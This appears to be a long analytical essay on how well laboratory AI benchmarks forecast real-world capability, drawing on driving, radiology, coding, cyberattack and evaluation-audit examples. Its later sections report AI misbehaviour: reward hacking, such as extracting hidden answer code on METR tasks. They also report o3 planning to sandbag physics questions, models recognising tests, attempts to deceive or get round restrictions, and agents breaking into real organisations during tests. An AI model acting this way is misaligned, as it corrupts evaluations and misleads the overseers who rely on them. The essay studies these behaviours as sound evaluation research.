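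If we accept the estimate of 1.4, AI helped modestly, though the benchmark scores might have suggested a large benefit. All three explanations for a gap could apply. The models often gave people wrong answers on one task, so they lacked some of the ability needed. The beginners may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners don't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Benchmark questions don't have this problem because experts write them in technical language.

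Misuse can't fully explain the results, though. People who used the models more did no better on the cell culture task, the only one with enough successes to check. Both groups also named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Some manual skills are probably easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions, however good. A written test can't show that a learner is limited by manual skill, just as Jilk's typed answers can't show whether a machine can tie a bowline.

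The comparison group also makes the benefit look smaller. Its members had search engines, textbooks and videos, so the trial measured what a model adds to the internet. That is the right measure for assessing the danger of releasing a model, but it is a poor test of whether the model understands virology, since an expert adviser might also add rather little to a good video.

### The patient in between

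Medicine provides a cleaner example of a gap caused by how people use a model. In a trial by Bean and colleagues with about 1,300 people, the models were good at naming medical conditions by themselves but did poorly when members of the public consulted them. The models had shown the necessary knowledge when working alone, so the problem must have been in their conversations with people.

Part of a doctor's skill is getting the important facts from a patient who doesn't know which facts are important, so we can't simply blame the users and treat the laboratory score as sound. If a patient mentions a headache but forgets to mention a stiff neck, a good doctor asks about the neck. A model that doesn't prompt for missing facts has a weakness, even if it would recognise the condition from a complete description. Burnell and colleagues would probably classify this as a weakness in social cognition.

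Whether such a result counts against a test therefore depends on what the test claims to measure. A set of written cases can be a good test of medical knowledge, but it has poor construct validity as a test of whether a model can diagnose patients, because it leaves out much of what diagnosis involves.

Testers can include conversation by having a second model play the patient or customer, but this only partly works. Caban describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite than real ones, which may have made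 them easier to help.

A medical program can fail in the field even when its users make no mistakes. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) mentions a widely used program from the company Epic that was supposed to alert hospitals to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had done well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients. The missed cases were the program's own failure, because it gave doctors no alert to act on.

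The sepsis program predicts a single illness, so its failure doesn't tell us much about tests of general cognition. It does show why a developer's own test results need checking elsewhere. Mondal and Bhardwaj list 28 cases in medicine, education, law and software where AI systems did well on tests but disappointed in use. They argue that people should stop relying on benchmarks, but a list of failures can't show how often a high score is followed by success.

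### Old models and new scores

The models in a field trial are usually out of date by the time the results are published. Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, but it had ended in August 2025, only about two weeks after GPT-5 became available to participants. METR's review by maintainers, published in March 2026, included no model newer than September 2025. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, and METR's follow-up suggests that the figure no longer holds even for the same developers.

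Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst the most advanced AI could do, and they expect beginners to become better at using it. The 5.2% is therefore no reason for reassurance about the models of late 2026, but it still matters because it comes from the largest trial of its kind.

An old trial would remain useful if it showed how much the field result improves when the laboratory score goes up, because people could then apply that relationship to newer models. A trial that compares one set of models with no AI can't show this. Experimenters would have to randomly assign participants a weaker or a stronger model and compare the results. He and colleagues couldn't compare models even after the fact, because the company's records didn't include which model each developer had used. A trial comparing two models might also be easier to recruit for, since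 developers who refuse to work without AI may accept last year's model.

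## How much earlier have laboratory tests given the signal?

A laboratory score can predict real-world success but come too late to give warning. The lead time depends on which laboratory signal and which real-world success one picks. It has ranged from more than a decade for driving to less than zero for cyberattacks, where the real-world success came first. Radiology and programming fall in between.

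### From an air base to Phoenix

In November 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Urban Challenge, a contest for self-driving vehicles at a closed air base in California. The vehicles had to merge, pass, park and cross intersections among other robots and human-driven cars. There were 11 vehicles, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Racing Wins $2M DARPA Urban Challenge*, and six finished, according to DARPA. DARPA officials also scored them on obeying California's driving rules. Because DARPA controlled the course, the traffic and the scoring, this was a laboratory test, though it used physical vehicles.

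Several events could set the real-world date. Waymo (2020), Alphabet's self-driving company, dates the first ride in a self-driving car on public roads to October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin. Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reports that a few hundred selected customers began riding without a safety driver in the summer of 2019, under non-disclosure agreements. On 8 October 2020 Waymo opened the driverless service to the public in Phoenix. By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026).

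| Real-world event | Date | Lead time from the Urban Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| First ride on public roads | October 2015 | 7 years 11 months |
| Driverless rides for selected customers | Summer 2019 | About 11 years 8 months |
| Driverless rides for the public | October 2020 | 12 years 11 months |
| More than 400,000 rides a week | February 2026 | 18 years 3 months |

October 2020 is probably the best end date, because from then on Waymo no longer chose its passengers. Starting the count at DARPA's 2005 desert race would lengthen the gap by two years, but the vehicles in that race didn't have to deal with traffic.

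Most of those 13 years seem to have gone into making the cars reliable. MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) describes a minor collision between two of the robots. The course was about 60 miles long, so the 11 vehicles had at least one collision in at most 660 miles of driving. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported 6 collisions per million miles in California, or one every 167,000 miles, counting even the slightest contact. Waymo's cars therefore drove at least 250 times as far per collision. The roads were different and one collision is very little data, but the gap is too large for either to matter much.

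Waymo's cars still get some human help, so if the event is a car that never needs a person, it hasn't happened yet. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 and says a remote team helped the cars about four times per 100 rides that quarter. Waymo's share of the market is also small. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* gives the company's own figure of 500,000 paid rides a week and puts Uber's total for 2025 at about 13.5 billion trips, or roughly 500 Uber trips for every Waymo ride.

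Driverless taxis arrived between ten and 15 years after the Urban Challenge, so a forecast based on it would have been wrong with a ten-year deadline but right with a 15-year one.

### The radiologists who stayed

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because he expected AI to read medical scans better within about five years. The laboratory signal came in 2017, when a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

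If the real-world event is use by about half of radiologists, the lead time was around seven years. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* cites a 2022 European survey in which 185 of 690 radiologists (27%) had used AI for diagnosis. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of American radiologists used AI at all. These figures cover different populations, so they don't show a trend. Much of the use is also modest. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* describes radiologists using AI to decide which scans to read first, sharpen images and help summarise reports.

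If the event is AI replacing radiologists, it hasn't happened after nine years. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,478 radiology training posts in 2026, up 5% in a year, though fewer people applied. Fortune (2026) reports that about 4,333 radiology jobs were open in March, that jobs took 130 days on average to fill, and that pay averaged $571,000 in 2025. In September, Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities* (2026) reported that Hinton admitted he had been "way early". He hadn't expected cheaper, faster scans to lead doctors to order so many more of them, and he had underestimated how much else radiologists do. He still thinks AI will eventually read nearly all scans.

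Some of the reasons Mousa gives concern the models themselves. A model's performance can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital, so its laboratory score can overstate how well it will work elsewhere. Other reasons would apply even to a perfect model. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has checked.

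Employment is therefore a poor measure of when the ability arrived. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could replace a great many radiologists now. The article disputes this. If he is right, the ability already exists, but job figures don't show it because of law and insurance.

Use can mislead in the other direction, by making a false alarm look correct. In trials in the 1990s, doctors read mammograms (breast X-rays) more accurately with an early kind of computer aid than without it. The US regulator approved such aids in 1998, and by 2010 American clinics were using them on about 74% of mammograms. A government that tracked only use would have concluded that the trials gave a correct alarm about a decade early. But when researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002, they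 found that clinics that had adopted the aids were doing 20% more biopsies and finding no more cancers, so the alarm was false when judged by results.

### From 2% to 98%

SWE-bench, the programming test built from real problems in open-source software, came out in October 2023. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of those problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49% in October 2024 and Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 is now at 98.2% on Mercor's list, though known faults in the test make scores this high hard to interpret.

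The best evidence for the real-world date is what AI companies report about their own code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025.

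If the signal is a score of about half on SWE-bench Verified, which came in October 2024, the lead time is zero for Google's figure of a quarter and 19 months for Anthropic's figure of 80%. If the signal is a score above 90%, the lead time for Anthropic's figure is one month.

Google's early figure doesn't necessarily mean that laboratory tests gave the signal late. Pichai's April 2025 update, which gave a share well over 30%, referred to people accepting suggestions from AI. Completing the line an engineer is typing takes much less ability than fixing a whole problem independently, and SWE-bench tests only the second. The 19 months may therefore be a fairer comparison, but it relies on data from one company, which sells the product it is measuring. The share of code also doesn't measure what the code achieves. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increased commits far more than finished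 releases.

### When the break-ins came first

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. A later signal came on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" rating for cyber ability, the top level in the company's risk policy.

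Real attacks had started before either of these. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. In July 2026, as Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber ability. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

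| Real-world event | Lead time if the signal is AISI's network (April 2026) | Lead time if the signal is OpenAI's rating (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign reported, November 2025 | −5 months | −10 months |
| First break-ins during Anthropic's tests, April 2026 | About 0 | −5 months |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | 3 months | −2 months |

Only one of the six lead times is clearly positive. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, so counting from detection would reduce the lead time in the first row by two months.

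The espionage campaign doesn't perfectly match AISI's test, because people chose the targets and made some of the decisions, while the model on the simulated network had to do everything itself. If we count only attacks that AI carried out without human direction, the first candidates are the break-ins of April 2026. Those happened during laboratory tests that accidentally reached the outside world. The testers learned what their models could do from the break-ins of strangers' systems, so the tests gave little, if any, advance warning.

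Publication dates matter too. Anthropic's break-ins began in April, but the public didn't hear about them until the end of July, after the attack on Hugging Face. AISI also records how many steps each model completes, so partial scores could have served as a signal before April.

The contrast with driving probably has a lot to do with how much failure people will tolerate. If an AI system succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the results are independent, an attacker who tries it on 100 organisations has a better than 99% chance of getting into at least one. A taxi that completed even 95% of its journeys would be unusable. The same laboratory score can therefore mean that one kind of real-world success is imminent and another is ten years away. Where a single success does serious harm, a tester should treat a much lower score as the signal.

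### Were the jumps real?

These lead times all depend on scores rising gradually enough for someone to notice the rise partway through. Jilk worried that scores might rise too suddenly for that, and the question became a well-known dispute soon after he wrote.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. On some arithmetic tasks, for instance, scores stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply above a certain size. If dangerous abilities behaved like this, testing small models would give no warning about large ones.

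Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases they examined used one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. The effect is the same as with the robot putting away toys. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 60% to 90%, its chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right rises from 8% to 59%.

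"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability can come from the scoring rule. When GPT-3's arithmetic answers were scored by how far they were from the correct ones, the improvement with model size looked smooth. The paper also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition systems, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsher scoring rule.

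Wei answered that for many tasks people care about all-or-nothing scoring, since an accountant has no use for a total with four correct digits out of five. That is a good point about when an ability becomes useful, but Schaeffer and colleagues have the better argument about when tests can first detect it. A tester who records partial credit can often see an ability developing before it becomes useful, even if it then becomes useful quite abruptly.

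However, performance that improves smoothly with model size may not improve smoothly over time. Developers release models every few months, and each may be much stronger than the last. A government sees only the models that exist, so a steep part of the curve can fall entirely between two releases.

### Five months on one scale

Ho and colleagues write that most benchmarks saturate "within years or even months". ARC-AGI-1, the first set of grid puzzles, took more than six years to saturate. ARC-AGI-3, its successor with video games, did not last nearly as long. The best score on ARC Prize's Standard harness was 0.50% at its release in March 2026, 30.2% on 24 July and 62.7% on 3 September.

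If OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester is about right, a model outscored the average person within six months of the test's release. Someone who ran the test only at its release and again in early September would have seen the best score go from 0.50% to 62.7%. Even someone who followed every release had only 41 days between the last score below the human average, which already looked serious, and the first score above it.

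FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, took longer to saturate. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated, 14 months after its launch. Epoch had meanwhile corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the first and last scores aren't strictly comparable.

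The formula that Ho and colleagues use to put benchmarks on one scale helps explain why some tests last so much longer than others. They estimate that the capability of the best models has been rising by 0.55 units a year, with a margin of error from 0.45 to 0.67. On their S-shaped curve, the time a benchmark takes to go from 5% to 95% is:

years = 5.9 ÷ (slope × 0.55)

A benchmark with a slope of 1 would last almost 11 years, and one with a slope of 3 would last about three and a half. FrontierMath Tier 4 would need a slope of about 10 to go from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, unless capability rose faster than 0.55 units a year.

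The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can soon do most of them, and the score rises quickly. If they range from very easy to very hard, the score rises slowly and the test gives more intermediate readings. This is an argument against Jilk's rule that people should average between 75% and 90% on every question. The rule keeps the questions within a narrow range of difficulty for people, and if the range is also narrow for machines, they could go from failing the test to passing it in a few months.

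Combining many benchmarks gives a longer-lasting scale. The combined capability score of Ho and colleagues rose steadily even as models neared the maximum score on individual tests. But a government can't predict from the overall trend alone when machines will be able to do a particular task. It also needs an estimate of the task's difficulty on the same scale, and these estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest tests. When every model scores close to zero, the scores give little indication of how far away success is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests, which would make the abilities look further off than they are.

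### What the forecasters expected

Experts have mostly underestimated how fast scores would rise. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach by June 2022. For MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils, the forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. For MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. On a test of resistance to deliberately altered images, the forecasters were slightly too optimistic.

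A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' median answer was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

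Forecasts of what AI would achieve outside the laboratory, by contrast, have often been too optimistic. Hinton expected AI to overtake radiologists within five years, and developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. People therefore underestimate the lead time, because laboratory results come sooner than they expect and real-world results come later. The cyberattacks are the obvious exception, and probably the case where a mistake would do the most harm.

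Extending a trend may work better than asking people. Ho and colleagues give a formula for converting a capability score into a time horizon. If we start from GPT-5 in August 2025 and add 0.55 units a year, the formula gives a 50% time horizon of about 10 hours for the best model in spring 2026. METR measured at least 16 hours for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but 10 hours is within its margin of error, so the trend was roughly right and perhaps a little low. For October 2028, the same trend gives 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

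## What makes a laboratory test raise a false alarm or stay silent?

Lead times and forecasts both rely on test scores being accurate. But a score can be too high, which tends to cause false alarms, or too low, which can leave people without a warning as AI systems gain an ability.

### Fixes the models had seen before

The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are on the internet along with their solutions, and developers collect training data there. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Google's model could do so from a problem's ID alone, and it gave the correct line numbers of the change.

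Contamination like this raises a model's score without improving its ability, because a model that remembers a fix doesn't have to work it out. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting that wasn't mentioned in the problem, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the setting from the software's release history. If memory explains all 31 successes, contamination added about six percentage points to the score.

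A developer can get a similar effect by training a model on problems that closely resemble the test's items. This is a modern form of what Jilk called test protocol engineering. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that how well leading models reason still depends on how much of the subject their training covered, and that this creates new forms of contamination.

The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose items the system's makers have not seen. ARC Prize keeps one set of tasks almost completely private and uses a "semi-private" set for models that run on companies' own servers. The companies must agree not to keep the semi-private tasks, but ARC Prize admits that some could leak, so it releases a new version of the test roughly once a year. It also compares each model's scores on the public and semi-private tasks. In ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, so a model should do worse on them, but GPT-5.6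 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. That might mean it had trained on similar games, but the evidence is weak because ARC Prize accepts differences of up to 15 points.

Secrecy also requires trust. *The Benchmark Trap* recounts how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, then advertised its o3 model's score on it. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. The account gives no evidence that OpenAI broke the promise, but outsiders would have found this very hard to check.

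### Eleven hours or 270

Even a secret test can produce too high a score if the model finds a way round it. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

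| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR, after excluding the cheating, had no results for several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which is several months older. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

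METR usually counts cheating as failure, which protects against false alarms but can make a score too low, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success seems worse for most purposes. The ability to find a hidden answer won't help an employer whose problem doesn't have one. In a test of hacking, though, that ability may be what a government wants to know about.

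To apply any of these rules, the tester has to know how the model got its answer. Kirgis and colleagues argue that testers should routinely read the logs, which record an agent's instructions, actions and results, often with its reasoning. They think even a better-designed test would need this check, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. A long log can run to millions of words or word fragments, so testers use language models to read it, and those models make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task, and that people can check a sample of the models' verdicts. This seems right, but it won't reveal cheating that neither the people nor the models can recognise.

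### Right answers marked wrong

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found faults that made scores too low. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the automatic checks required details of one particular solution, such as a function name that the problem didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the checks tested for features that the problem didn't describe.

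OpenAI audited only problems that a good model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362. It amounts to 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the whole test. A model that failed those 82 and solved all the others would score about 84%. In the six months before the audit, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Someone watching for a warning could have concluded that progress in programming was slowing, when the models may have been running out of problems they could pass legitimately.

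Claude Opus 5.5 has since scored 98.2%, according to Mercor's list. If that score covers all 500 problems, the model failed only nine, so it passed at least 73 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, but memory seems a more likely explanation for most of those passes.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A model that passed only the sound tasks could score no more than about 70%, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. In 9.4% of the tasks, the fault human reviewers named most often was that the checks were too lenient and let incomplete work through.

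The answer keys to mathematics tests can be wrong too. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update dealt with errors in 42% of them. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all models' scores rose while their ranking barely changed. Part of the rise on the hardest problems, from 31% in January to 97.6% in September, therefore probably came from correcting the test. Errors in a test can hide progress for months, which then appears all at once when they are fixed. Epoch AI had kept the problems unpublished, which helped keep them out of training data but also meant that few mathematicians could spot the errors.

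Kirgis and colleagues found faulty items in τ-Bench Airline, a customer service simulation, by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed and that better agents failed more often. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as answer keys inconsistent with the airline's policy. The 13 models completed an average of 20.8% of tasks in all five attempts with the faulty tasks included and 40.0% without them, which implies an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks alone.

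A search for errors in a test that starts from failed tasks is unlikely to find wrong answers marked right, so correcting the errors it finds tends to raise scores. Airline tests have also marked wrong answers right. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks, presumably because the correct response was often to refuse the customer's request. Testers should therefore also examine a sample of successes and run a deliberately useless agent to see what it scores.

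### A player that forgets its last move

A model can also score too low because of poor prompts or tools. OpenAI reports that the official harness behind GPT-5.6 Sol's first ARC-AGI-3 results discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI then turned on two settings from its own products, which kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

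GPT-6 Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize measured 96.7% on the harness that uses OpenAI's memory features with reasoning turned off, and 62.7% on the Standard harness at the highest reasoning setting.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it allows a comparison of companies' models and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. OpenAI replies that its customers don't use the models that way. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet accepts general settings that any user can switch on, provided that testers report the settings and the cost, but he doesn't accept a harness built for the test. Noqta, a technology blog, gives an example of the problem with such a harness. ARC Prize reportedly found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game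 and 0% on another with a harness tuned to particular public games.

OpenAI has the better argument for comparing models with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move is at a disadvantage. Extra tools can instead give the model an advantage. In a further experiment, Astra could write and run its own programs during the games, whereas ARC Prize's human testers didn't even have a scratch pad.

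When a test is meant to serve as a warning, the tester should also try the best tools that users could realistically have. A low score may only reflect a poor setup, and there could always be a better one. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity agents whose results kept improving as testers let them generate many times more text. A low score from an agent that could generate only a little text is therefore weak evidence that the model can't hack.

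### Unclear aims and lucky scores

Even a test with no faulty items can mislead if nobody has defined what it should measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks for language models. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure, or none.

A "reasoning" test that consists entirely of mathematics problems can cause errors in both directions. A model trained heavily in mathematics might score high and raise a false alarm about its reasoning in general. A model that reasons well about people and objects but is bad at algebra would score low, and the test would give no warning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends comparing a test with others, much as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* did. This works for mathematics,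 which has many tests, but is harder for an ability such as metacognition, for which Burnell and colleagues found few good ones.

Luck can also raise or lower a score. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites the same review as finding that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Suppose a tester raises an alarm when a model scores at least 55% on a test of 100 unrelated questions. A model whose true success rate is 50% will reach that score about 18% of the time. If the tester tries ten such models, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. Repeating the test with new questions would catch most of these errors, but it costs more, and new questions are scarce.

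### When a model recognises the test

People often behave differently when they know they are being tested, and models may too. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which o3 planned to answer physics questions wrongly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. In another run, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly, which no one could have learned from the score alone.

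It is hard to say how fast this recognition is increasing. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that claims about it need explicit conditions, a stated number of cases and a clear scoring method. Without these, a higher rate in a newer model could come from a change in the test. Evidence of a rise in related behaviour is better. METR found a record rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI told METR of a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get round restrictions.

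A model's recognition that it is being tested matters most when a low score is supposed to be reassuring. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that it would fail the test 95% of the time without the ability and 10% of the time with it. A failure would then reduce the chance that the model has the ability to about 10%. But if a capable model recognises half of its tests and deliberately fails those, a failure reduces the chance only to 37%. Any deliberate failure makes a low score weaker evidence that the ability is absent. Recognition could also cause a false alarm, if a model takes more care in a test than at work.

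METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Reading a model's reasoning helps only if training hasn't taught the model to hide its intentions there. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding that kind of training, but says ordinary pre-release testing can't settle the question, because doing so would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

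### Who audits the auditors?

OpenAI's audits of the two programming tests are useful, but OpenAI also competes on those tests, so it benefits if its models' failures turn out to be the test's fault. It did, however, report that its own model had memorised answers. An independent auditor would be more convincing, but would need time and money. Having six engineers review each of 138 problems takes at least 828 reviews. Auditors also disagree. On SWE-bench Pro, the review led by AI agents found 27.4% of the tasks broken, while human engineers found 34.1%.

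Outside testers often depend on the companies too. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, though it says donors get no influence or access to private tasks. Three outside academics review its methods, but they don't check every result.

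An audit must also cover how companies report their scores. TNW writes that Fortune found OpenAI had changed five measures on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra after publishing it. The model's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested that companies should have to explain such changes. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. An auditor could catch that by running every test on the version that customers receive.

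### The same faults outside the laboratory

Real-world tests avoid some of these faults. When an AI runs a café, there is no answer key that could mark a good decision wrong. A robot can't have memorised a stranger's kitchen, though it may have trained in thousands of similar ones. An agent that works for a year among real customers has fewer reasons to suspect that it is being tested, unless the news has covered the experiment.

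Mona's forgotten orders at the Stockholm café were due to its harness as well as its model, and the early rush of curious customers could have raised a false alarm by making it look like a better manager than it was. Profit is also an unclear measure of ability. An agent whose only goal is profit could cheat by misleading suppliers or officials, which would do them real harm.

A company can also engineer a demonstration. Suppose a robot succeeds in making coffee once in every five attempts. If the company films 20 attempts, there is a 99% chance that at least one will succeed, and the company can publish only a successful one. It can also practise in the kitchen beforehand and have a remote operator ready to help. To prevent this, outsiders would have to run the trial, fix the number of attempts in advance and record any human help. The more of the trial they control, the more the demonstration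 resembles a laboratory test.

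## How can cheap and costly tests be used together?

A coffee test run by outsiders would need willing householders, transport for the robot and someone to record every attempt, so it is unlikely to be repeated for every new model. Laboratory tests are usually much cheaper, but this is no longer always true for the most advanced models.

### The price of one result

Running GPT-6 Astra through ARC-AGI-3 at all six reasoning settings must have cost at least $156,000 in computing, since the cheapest setting cost about $26,000. Epoch AI's runs on unsolved math problems used over $220,000 of computing.

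By comparison, METR paid developers $150 an hour in its first randomised trial of AI at work. If the 246 tasks averaged two hours, the developers' pay came to about $74,000, less than half the cost of Astra's six runs. (That leaves out the METR staff who ran the trial.)

| Test | What one result took | What a new model would need |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, one model at one setting | About $26,000 of computing at the cheapest | The same again |
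| Remote Labor Index, one agent | At most $7,200 of computing, and 720 human judgments | The same again |
| ARC-AGI-3 human baseline | About 500 people, or $57,500 at one paid session each | Nothing, while the games stay the same |
| METR's human task times | 2,529 hours of skilled people's attempts | Nothing, until models outgrow the tasks |
| Randomised trial in biology | 153 people, for up to 24,000 hours in total | New beginners |
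| Figure's robot trial | 30 rented homes and 420 attempts | Homes that the new model hasn't trained in |

The human baselines are expensive, but testers can reuse them for many models. Testers can't reuse the biology trial in the same way, because its participants are no longer beginners after 39 sessions in a laboratory.

Laboratory tests wear out too. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a formula for how well a question separates good models from better ones:

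usefulness = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

φ is a curve with a single peak at zero, so a question is most useful when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become, for instance because it is in the training data. As models improve, only harder questions can distinguish between them, and fewer experts can write those.

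Esposito and Zhang conclude that replacing worn-out questions gets more and more expensive. This follows largely from their assumption that the cost of a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, although they also present labour-market data on more than 1,000 professionals. They add that private test makers will spend too little on good questions, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

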